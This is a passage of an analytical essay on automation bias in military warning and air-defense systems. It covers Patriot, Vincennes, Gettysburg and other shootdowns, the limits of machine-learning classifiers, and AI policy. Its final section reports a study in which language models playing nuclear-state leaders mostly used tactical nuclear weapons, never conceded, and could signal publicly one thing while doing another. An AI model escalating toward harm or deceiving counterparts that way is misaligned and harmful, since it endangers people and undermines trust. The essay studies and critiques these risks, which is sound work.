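In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside each instruction made a significant difference to either kind of error. Telling participants that they must verify everything had no clear effect. Participants who were taught about automation bias beforehand followed an average of 2.6 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events when the aid was silent.

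In the experiment with pairs, the second person also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. The result therefore shows only that a distracted colleague helps little, though such distraction is realistic in a busy command post. A second person with nothing else to do might have caught more mistakes.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning display falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

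Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots in a simulator tended to remember seeing expected cues that had never appeared. Some of the Vincennes crew made a comparable mistake when they remembered the airliner's fall after it was hit as a descent before the shot. In both cases, people's accounts were unreliable evidence of what they had checked.

The same study found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But the experimenters' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

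### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (preprint 2023, published 2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied the question in a military setting. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an image whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice and could change their answer.

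The advice came at random from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and could be right or wrong. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the chance of switching depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. In the statistical model, that chance was 20 percent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 percent for those in between, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a beginner's overconfidence that fades with experience.

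But some participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so switching alone doesn't show automation bias. The task was also very hard for them. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds with no time limit, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is almost guessing can reasonably adopt the advice of a system described as well tested.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted how often participants followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, where the image contained enough information to find the right answer.

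The civilians did this in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. These reported percentages look low partly because the trials seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 702 people playing five easy rounds each would produce about 1,560 trials with AI advice, close to the 1,592 reported. In a regression limited to rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates are 18.2 percent for civilians and 8.3 percent for cadets.

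The cadets also responded more to evidence of testing. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, while the civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both conditions. Trusting a well-tested adviser more would suggest good calibration, but the advice was equally likely to be wrong in both conditions.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The difference remains after adjusting for practice scores, but the regression cannot account for everything else that distinguishes people who choose a military academy, or for the three years between the two surveys.

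Their finding on algorithm aversion is less convincing. They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. If the AI was right in about half of all trials, participants would have rejected some 90 percent of its correct advice. More likely, the count includes participants who already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed.

### Are students a fair substitute for crews?

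A professional crew should do better than students in a laboratory, who have had only minutes of practice and whose errors hurt nobody. The cadets' results give some support to that view, but the cadets were taking an introductory course on international relations, and their task of looking at pictures of aircraft for ten seconds had little in common with a night shift in a war.

The pilots who shut down a working engine did so despite their experience. The Vincennes crew also had preparation. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reports that they had trained with Aegis for a year and had practiced for a hostile aircraft in airspace that also contained commercial flights. It also reports that they had never been under the pressure of real combat, and that GAO had criticized the Navy for not putting Aegis crews under realistic stress in operational tests.

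Training can also make automation bias worse. The Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the system, so they were following instructions when they accepted its classification. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures telling soldiers to trust an algorithm too much would be the organization's error, even if no individual operator was biased.

The laboratory also differs from a command post in how often the automation fails, which probably makes the laboratory error rates too low. The aid in the flight simulator failed on 12 events in 100, and the advice in the aircraft surveys was as likely to be wrong as right, but a real system may work correctly for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

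The exact percentages therefore do not apply to missile crews. But the experiments show that people often follow a false prompt even when better evidence is in front of them, and the pilots' behavior shows that professional experience alone does not prevent this.

### Hindsight bias

People who know how a situation ended tend to overestimate how predictable the ending was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. Hawley saw an obvious example in the reprimand that the Army board recommended after the F-18 shootdown, since the board's members already knew what the missiles had hit.

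The same bias can make a decision look better than it was because it turned out well. Petrov's success does not prove that his reasoning was reliable. He put the odds of an attack at 50/50 and then reported the alert as a false alarm. If the missiles had been real, investigators could have used the same facts to accuse him of ignoring the highest level of warning.

Comparing the crews with others who faced similar evidence at the time, also without knowing the outcome, can reduce hindsight bias. The captain of the USS Sides was right about Flight 655, and Alpha Battery's officers were right about the F-18 pilot's wingman, so the available evidence could support the right answer. But the Sides and Alpha Battery were under less pressure, so their judgments do not show that the other crews were careless.

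The experiments avoid part of the problem because the experimenters decided in advance which prompts were false. But the experiments also made the right answer unusually clear. Skitka's participants knew that their gauges were never wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such reference, and the lack of an IFF reply seemed to confirm the computer's mistake.

### When does a check add information?

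The odds formula from the previous section also applies to a human check. Suppose an operator approves fraction a of the machine's correct recommendations and fraction b of its wrong ones. Approval then multiplies the odds that a recommendation is correct by a / b. If the operator approves everything, a / b is 1 and the approval adds no information.

The students in the flight simulator responded correctly to 94 percent of the events that the aid announced correctly and followed 65 percent of its false instructions. A student's agreement with the aid therefore multiplied the odds that the aid was right by about 1.4 (0.94 / 0.65). In the hypothetical nuclear example, agreement from an independent radar multiplied the odds by 990.

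To do much better, an operator needs evidence unaffected by the machine's error, such as the direct sensor data that showed the November 1979 attack warning was false. That evidence also has to reach the person who decides, and the correct assessment of the airliner by the Sides's crew never did.

The operator also needs time to read the evidence before the default takes effect. Alpha Battery's officers had that time, unlike Echo Battery's crew.

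Knowing how the machine fails can partly replace outside evidence. It helped Petrov, and it helped Echo Battery's commanders the day after the F-18 shootdown. But it is a weaker safeguard than outside evidence, because an unfamiliar error may look exactly like a real attack.

People may also catch more mistakes if they form their own judgment before they see the machine's. Participants in the aircraft surveys had to answer first, and then followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 18 percent of the relevant rounds for civilians and 8 percent for cadets. The students in the flight simulator, who received the prompt at the same time as the event, followed 65 percent of false instructions. The tasks differed in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the order. Still, a Patriot crew saw the missile symbol first and had to find reasons to doubt it.

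American policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley writes that nobody has clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". An operator who had ten seconds to decide, no outside data and training that discouraged doubt would add almost nothing to the computer's classification by approving it.

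## What was changed afterwards, and did the changes work?

After each incident, engineers or commanders changed something. The repairs that lasted best blocked one specific path for error, such as the connection between NORAD's test computers and its live displays. Repairs that depended on better training or more skeptical crews were harder to maintain. In December 2024 an American cruiser shot down a US Navy fighter, and investigators found causes similar to those of the 1988 and 2003 shootdowns.

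### Separate computers and a second viewing angle

After the alarm of November 1979, Brown first banned connecting the test computer without notice. NORAD later built a separate test facility outside Cheyenne Mountain for about $16 million. This was better protection than the rule, which staff could forget to follow, because a computer with no link to the live displays cannot put a simulated attack on them. The facility did not cover every source of test data, though, and would not have prevented the two errors of March 1980, which began at a radar and at a ground station in Australia.

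The new message checks were a similarly direct fix for the June 1980 fault. No published account describes either fault happening again, but NORAD has not published its later false alarm rates, so the public record does not show how well the whole system worked.

In 1984 the Soviet Union stationed a satellite over the Atlantic that could catch errors like the one in 1983, because clouds that reflect sunlight toward one satellite rarely reflect it toward another at a different angle. The Washington Post reported that programmers also rewrote the software meant to filter out reflections. But the new satellite depended on the same control center as the others, Serpukhov-15, and a fire there in 2001 cut contact with several satellites at once.

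Nobody has publicly reported a second false alarm from sunlight. This is weak evidence that the changes worked, since the Soviet authorities kept the first one secret for years. The Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995 began when radars correctly detected a real rocket, so better satellite filtering could not have prevented it.

### What the Navy learned from the Vincennes

Crowe proposed better displays to the Navy, which also paid for a longer research program, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). The program began in 1990 and ran for most of the decade. Cannon-Bowers and Salas collected many of its results in *Making Decisions Under Stress* (1998).

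Researchers built a prototype display for a ship's captain and his tactical adviser. It plotted the history of an aircraft's height, so nobody had to remember earlier readings. It also listed the evidence for and against each explanation of what the aircraft was doing, so an officer convinced that a track was an F-14 would still see the facts that did not fit. In simulated encounters, experienced officers using the prototype asked fewer questions to clarify the situation and were more likely to take suitable defensive action in time.

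Another group trained teams to pass on information before anyone asked for it, to correct each other's mistakes, and to review their own performance after each exercise. Teams trained this way did better in simulators. On the Vincennes, such habits might have led someone to challenge the tactical information coordinator when he reported that the aircraft was descending.

These results are encouraging, but they come from simulators, where nobody expects to die. The Navy's later record is weaker evidence than it seems. After the Vincennes, more than 36 years passed without a publicly known case of an American Aegis ship mistakenly shooting down another crewed aircraft, but for most of that time the ships rarely had to decide under fire whether to shoot.

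### Patriot's new software and the test of 2006

The Army's main technical response to the 2003 shootdowns was a software package called Post-Deployment Build 6. The Army also tried out a new Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, which would take over the decision to fire from the two people in a battery's control van. Hawley compares the center to the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. More people with more information should be better at recognizing friendly aircraft, but the Vincennes's crew made their mistakes in the same kind of room. The new center would also have to decide fast enough to stop a ballistic missile.

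Hawley's team evaluated human performance in an operational test of the package. During the preparations, from the fall of 2005 through the summer of 2006, they saw that the soldiers were completing the scheduled training events without reaching the required level of skill. In the test itself, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as lost network connections and tracks that the system dropped or matched incorrectly.

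The test could not show whether the new software and the coordination center worked well, because poorly trained soldiers might have failed with any equipment. It did show that the Army had not yet fixed the problems in how crews and equipment performed together. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the new version required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. Even so, according to Hawley, these problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the software to units.

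Hawley had a stake in how this result was explained. His team had recommended giving operators more control, so the failed test reflected badly on changes he supported. But the team had also warned about poor training, and blaming the failure on training supported that warning.

By 2017 Hawley thought the reforms had partly lasted. He thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had added oversight to the decision to fire. Instructors taught crews to question the computer's classification and included incidents like those of 2003 in exercises. But courses were not much longer than before, and the Army had added most of the new material to an old curriculum. It still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became experts. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

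The Air Force's 2003 restriction on Patriot units was still in place. Of the changes, it probably depends least on the judgment of a battery's crew, though it slows the response to ballistic missiles.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning their parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow thought that adding safety devices could make such systems less safe, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

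Safety measures helped to cause two of the incidents. NORAD's line-test messages contributed to the one in June 1980, and Patriot's standby setting contributed to the one in April 2003.

Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He also argued that organizations learn less from accidents than they could because they have reasons to hide their errors, blame low-ranking staff and describe near misses as proof that the safeguards worked.

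Hawley's colleagues reviewed about 20 years of the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot and found no mention of the Vincennes case, although it had been widely discussed in their field and involved a similar task. When tests before 2003 revealed problems, officials tended to call them training issues that could be fixed later, but most were not fixed.

Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley started from the observation that some organizations do dangerous, complicated work every day and have remarkably few serious accidents. They studied air traffic control, nuclear power plants and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Consolini described how such organizations let authority pass to whoever has the relevant expertise when the pace increases. Researchers in this field also credit constant training, people and equipment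 that can back each other up, and a culture in which juniors report mistakes. La Porte did not claim that these practices make accidents impossible.

NORAD's conferences had some features of high-reliability organizations, such as daily practice and people at other command posts who could contradict headquarters. Patriot units lacked them, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that the units were still not high-reliability organizations. He considered errors like those of 2003 normal accidents in Perrow's sense, but he did not think this excused the Army, because training and caution could still make such errors rarer.

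The two schools are hard to test against each other with so few cases. Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will happen but not how often, so one accident in 30 years could support either side. The high-reliability researchers chose organizations that were already doing well, so it is hard to know whether those organizations' habits caused their good records.

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer whose method McCarthy applied to the Tornado, objects that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, but safety depends on how all the parts, including people and procedures, behave together. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), she and her colleagues argue that a system can therefore be reliable but unsafe, and that adding backup parts does not help if the design is wrong. They also think Perrow gives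 up too early, because engineers can often remove a dangerous interaction instead of adding another safeguard.

Patriot illustrates her distinction, since in 2003 it was highly reliable against missiles and still dangerous to friendly aircraft. NORAD's test facility is the kind of repair she favors, because it removed a path by which an error could spread. One weakness of her approach is that an analyst can find a missing control after any accident, so it is most useful when engineers identify the missing control beforehand.

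### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an air defense unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran for Kyiv. All 176 people on the Boeing 737 died. Hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Its forces expected retaliation, but the authorities had left the airspace open to civilian flights.

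In its final report, published in March 2021, Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board found that the crew had not correctly realigned their mobile launcher with north after moving it. Every direction on their display was therefore wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner was southeast of the unit, at a bearing of 143 degrees, but the display showed it in the southwest, at 250 degrees, so it seemed to be approaching Tehran when it was climbing away from the city's main airport.

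The misalignment rotated the aircraft's position and course by the same angle, so the two were consistent and gave the crew no sign of a fault. It did not affect the height or speed, which were those of an airliner after takeoff. The operator reported the target, but his message did not reach the coordination center. He fired a missile without approval, which the procedures did not allow, and then fired a second.

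Ukraine and Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, rejected the report as incomplete. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that Iran had planned the shootdown, but what is known about the misalignment comes mainly from Iran's own account. Closing the airspace would have protected the airliner whether or not that account is right. Iran had good reason to know the danger because it had lost Flight 655 in similar circumstances.

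### The Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which summarizes the Navy's investigation.

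The carrier group had launched its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen hours before, and the Houthis had replied with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. The crew mistook the returning jets for more cruise missiles. They believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

Several things that could have corrected the crew's errors aboard USS Gettysburg were not working. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated faults in the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and in Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The operators on duty did not know that IFF had failed, so they had no reason to discount a missing reply. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and the radar plane overhead was having problems too.

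The Tornado's crew had not known that their own transponder was faulty. This time the fault was on the ship, where somebody could have found it before the shot. The ship's crew had seen IFF fail several times during the deployment but had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command.

People also failed to stop the shooting in time. Air Force Times reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and that the officer supervising the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. According to TWZ, others called for a cease-fire, but people on the ship ignored or did not hear the calls. As with the USS Sides in 1988, people nearby had correct information, but it did not change the decision.

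The Gettysburg was responsible for the group's air defense, but its crew and the rest of the group hardly knew each other's habits. The ship had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that night's strikes. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) lists too little joint training, poor cohesion and a "lack of forceful backup" among the causes. Forceful backup means that subordinates speak up when they think the captain is wrong. TADMUS researchers had worked on this skill in the 1990s, and the published findings do not show how much training in it the Gettysburg's crew had received.

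Investigators also criticized the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They mostly blamed the captain and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy had relieved him of command in January 2025. It had treated Rogers far more leniently, though his mistake killed 290 people and this one killed nobody. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had also failed, because he had not considered the combined risk of faulty equipment and limited practice.

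| Cause | Earlier case | Flight 752 | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew expected an attack | Vincennes, both Patriot cases | Yes | Yes |
| Operators did not know that their equipment was giving them bad information | Both Patriot cases | Yes, a misaligned radar | Yes, faulty IFF |
| A lost connection kept out better information | Patriot and the Tornado | Yes | Partly: Link 16 was unreliable |
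| A correct warning did not change the decision | Vincennes and the Sides | None known | Yes |
| The system fired without a specific human decision | Patriot and the F-18 | No | No |

Most of the causes that did not recur were specific technical problems, such as simulated attacks appearing on live displays or an order that unexpectedly started an automatic launch. The causes that did recur involved what crews expected, how they communicated, or equipment faults they had not been told about. This fits the repair record, because engineers can permanently remove a bad connection, but each new crew has to learn to question what its screens show.

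A Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF software fault affected ships across the fleet. The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct faults in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. Nobody has yet published evidence on whether these changes work.

The same deployment also makes aircraft carriers, one of La Porte's best examples, look less safe. The Truman lost two more F/A-18s in the spring of 2025. One rolled overboard during a sharp turn to evade a missile, after its brakes failed. The other was lost when a cable that stops landing aircraft broke, and investigators cited poor maintenance, too few people and insufficient training. La Porte's group had observed carriers in peacetime. Combat and staff shortages seem to have weakened the habits he credited for their safety, although two losses among so many flights do not show that those habits are useless.

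### Grozny and Kuwait

Official findings on the other recent cases are less detailed. On 25 December 2024, three days after the Gettysburg incident, a Russian air defense system damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines plane as it tried to land in Grozny. The plane crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. In April 2026 the Russian and Azerbaijani governments attributed the crash to the unintended activation of a Russian air defense system, according to The Insider's *Moscow and Baku announce resolution of conflict over AZAL airliner shot down*.

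Those words suggest that a machine fired by itself, but President Vladimir Putin had said that people decided to fire and the missiles then malfunctioned. JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences* quotes his October 2025 explanation that Russian forces launched two missiles at Ukrainian drones and that a technical malfunction made them explode about ten meters from the airliner. Russian investigators closed their criminal case in December 2025 without holding anyone responsible, so no public investigation supports either version. Azerbaijan has argued, as Gazeta Prawna's *Katastrofa samolotu Azerbaijan Airlines* reports, that proper coordination of the airspace would have prevented the crash, and the same could be said of Flight 752.

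In March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US Air Force F-15Es over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* reports that US Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said the cause was under investigation. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired the missiles. If that is right, a fighter pilot made the final decision, and the case provides little evidence about ground batteries like Patriot. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, notes that the Congressional Research Service still counted the three jets as friendly-fire losses in September.

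About 21 hours before the F-15Es went down, the defenses in Kuwait had made the opposite error and missed an Iranian drone, which hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba and killed six soldiers. The Army's investigation found that no radar detected the drone and no alarm sounded, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The soldiers had left their bunkers about 20 minutes before the strike, after a loudspeaker announced "all clear". CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that defenders intercepted most of the Iranian weapons in what the Army called the heaviest sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War.

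No published finding connects the two events. But a commander who has just lost soldiers to an undetected drone has a strong reason to fire sooner at the next unidentified track, which makes friendly aircraft overhead more dependent on their IFF replies.

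## Would machine learning fail in the same ways?

Engineers wrote the rules that Patriot's computer used to recognize a missile. With machine learning, engineers instead collect labeled examples, such as recorded tracks of aircraft and missiles. A program then adjusts thousands or millions of numbers in a classifier until the classifier's output matches the labels as often as possible. The classifier usually gives a score, such as a 97 percent chance that a track is a missile, but nobody has written down the rule behind it.

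Hawley called Patriot's hand-written engagement rules "brittle" because they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. A learned classifier can weigh many weak clues together instead of applying fixed limits, but it can be brittle too, because it is reliable only for cases that resemble its training examples. Chatham House makes a similar point about 1983. Programmers could have given a computer Petrov's rule about the number of missiles, but they cannot foresee every situation, and a system trained in one environment may not work in another.

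| Past error | What a learned classifier might have changed |
|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979: a simulated attack on live displays | Nothing, or it might have made things worse, because engineers would have had to train it on simulated attacks |
| NORAD, June 1980: a chip inserted false missile counts | Nothing, because the error arose after the computers had analyzed the sensor data |
| Oko, 1983: sunlight that looked like launches | It could have helped if the training data included such reflections, but Oko had been on duty for only about a year |
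| Vincennes, 1988: a crew that misread good data | It could have marked a climbing aircraft on an airway as a probable airliner, if the crew had looked at the display and believed it |
| Patriot, 2003: a Tornado classified as a missile | This depends on the training data |
| Patriot, 2003: a missile track where there was an F-18 or nothing | It could have helped if engineers had recorded earlier false tracks and trained it on them |

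A better classifier would also have left the Patriot crews with the same short deadlines, and real attacks would have been just as rare.

### The Tornado's descent

Suppose the Army had trained a classifier on 10,000 simulated anti-radiation missiles and 10,000 recorded flights by friendly aircraft. (All numbers in this example are invented.) None of the missiles answered an IFF query, and 1 percent of the aircraft failed to answer, so a missing reply was 100 times as common among missiles. Steep descents occurred in 80 percent of the missile tracks and 1 percent of the flights, so they were 80 times as common among missiles. If the two clues are independent, a steep descent without a reply favors a missile by 8,000 to 1, and the classifier's output would be a 99.99 percent probability that the track is a missile.

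Conditions in Kuwait were different. Mode 4 worked very poorly throughout the war, so suppose 20 percent of friendly aircraft did not reply. Suppose also that half of the aircraft near the battery were making steep combat landings. The ratios for the two clues then fall to 5 and 1.6, and together they favor a missile by only 8 to 1. If there was one anti-radiation missile for every 10,000 friendly flights, the odds of a missile after both clues are 8 to 10,000, a probability of less than 0.1 percent, but the classifier would still output 99.99 percent.

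Engineers could correct part of this error without new data by adjusting for how rare missiles are, which would lower the reported probability to 44 percent. The rest of the error comes from the change in conditions, which they could measure only in Kuwait or somewhere similar.

A classifier trained on whole tracks might have done better, because it could learn that the first few seconds of a steep descent are poor evidence.

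To tell whether machine learning would have prevented the Tornado shootdown, engineers would need Patriot radar recordings of combat landings by several types of aircraft, including some with their transponders off, and tracks of real anti-radiation missiles. They would then have to test the classifier on bases and aircraft that were absent from its training data. If they divided flights from a single base at random between training and testing, the test would contain near copies of the training examples, and the error rate would look too low.

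### Learning without real attacks

Nuclear warning has a more basic data problem. Missile tests and space launches provide many real rocket plumes, so a classifier can learn to recognize a launch. But there has never been a nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to simulate one, and the classifier would learn whatever they assumed. If they believed, as Petrov's instructors did, that an attack would be massive, the classifier might dismiss a small one.

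The classifier's confidence is also hard to check. A classifier is well calibrated if about 90 percent of the alarms it scores at 90 percent turn out to be real. Engineers can count its false alarms, but they cannot check its calibration for nuclear attacks, because no alarm has ever been real. Petrov knew Oko well enough to distrust its reliability level, but an officer looking at a learned score would rarely know enough to notice a similar anomaly.

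Hand-written rules are also easier to inspect. The Board of Inquiry could see that Patriot's missile criteria were too broad, and the Army could have narrowed them. A large neural network has no single rule to edit, so engineers would have to retrain and retest it. But readable rules help only if somebody checks them, and the Army went to war without narrowing Patriot's criteria.

AI can also write the rules. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect in September 2026. The instruction treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions.

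### Could AI give leaders more time?

The main argument for AI in warning systems is that it could combine evidence from many sensors faster than people can. Records of NORAD's routine conferences would give engineers many examples of harmless detections. A classifier trained on them could identify familiar causes in seconds, leaving people more time to examine the other detections.

The 2013 model of accidental nuclear war gives a rough idea of the benefit of faster analysis. In the model, staff take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve a possible threat. If AI halved that time, the risk would fall during a 30-day crisis with 15 possible threats. The chance that at least one would take longer to resolve than the roughly 20 minutes available in an attack by land-based missiles would drop from about 5 percent to less than 0.02 percent. For submarine missiles, which leave leaders only 3.25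 minutes, it would drop from almost certain to about 92 percent. Faster analysis would therefore help much less when leaders have little time. Reducing the number of possible threats would help in both cases.

Combining the sensors could also remove the safeguard that worked in November 1979, the direct sensor data that officers could compare with NORAD's display. If a program merged everything into one score before anyone saw it, a fault in that program could corrupt all the information officers received. Designers could avoid this by keeping the direct lines and showing each sensor's evidence separately.

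Commanders might also use the time AI saves to fire sooner. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026 and has not made public. According to the doctrine, AI will shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle" and "increase the tempo of operations".

### What governments plan and promise

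Section 1638 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 permits AI in nuclear early warning and strategic communications but keeps the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, according to Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. Encode is an advocacy group that helped develop the provision. Warning and decision are hard to separate in practice, because a president with seven minutes to decide relies heavily on the warning system's reports.

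In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was political and included no means of verification. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) count seven nuclear-armed states that have made such a commitment in some form, all except Israel and North Korea: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. They point out that AI could still influence the assessments and options that reach leaders.

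Biden's guidance for American agencies covered some of that influence. It barred them from using AI to remove people from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decision. In June 2026 President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance, but the 2025 law still applies. The replacement memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), orders agencies to adopt AI faster and does not mention nuclear weapons, though it calls for a classified annex.

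The new memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Patriot's automatic mode would meet that definition, because an operator could watch it and stop a launch.

For other weapons, the main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The Federation of American Scientists quotes its definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Patriot in automatic mode also fits this definition. The directive aims to limit failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The causes it lists include human error, malfunctions and degraded communications, all of which occurred in the cases from 1979 to 2003.

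The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase almost as open to interpretation as the "positive human control" that Hawley criticized. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official and later a co-author of the aircraft identification experiments, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

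Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. In July, while that work was still under way, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions needed only an update. The deadline has passed, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

Policy may be heading toward more automation. The revised targeting doctrine contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In Patriot's terms, this would be a move from semi-automatic to automatic mode. The doctrine also raises the possibility of "completely autonomous systems", while warning of serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's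 AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current systems, so the statement is compatible with the doctrine's account of future ones.

Public documents contain less information about AI in air and missile defense. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that a Senate spending bill would provide $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, the planned American missile defense system, and another $170 million for missile defense software. The article does not describe what AI would do in either.

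In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster approval of defenses against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a system. That requirement is understandable after an undetected drone killed six soldiers in Kuwait. The memo also bars the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. For a learned classifier, unfamiliar air traffic could be such a change even if the equipment stays the same.

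More institutions and rules may follow. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it two months later, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported progress in Congress in July. But Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version of the annual defense bill that month to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Congress had still not settled the final bill in November.

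### Language models in simulated crises

A military would be more likely to use large language models, which generate text, to summarize reports or suggest options than to classify radar tracks. Two experiments published in 2026 tested what such models choose in a nuclear crisis.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

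Each model played a side 14 times, including games against itself. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of these, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in nine. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases resulted from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

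GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. This is worrying for nuclear warning, where there is always a deadline. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

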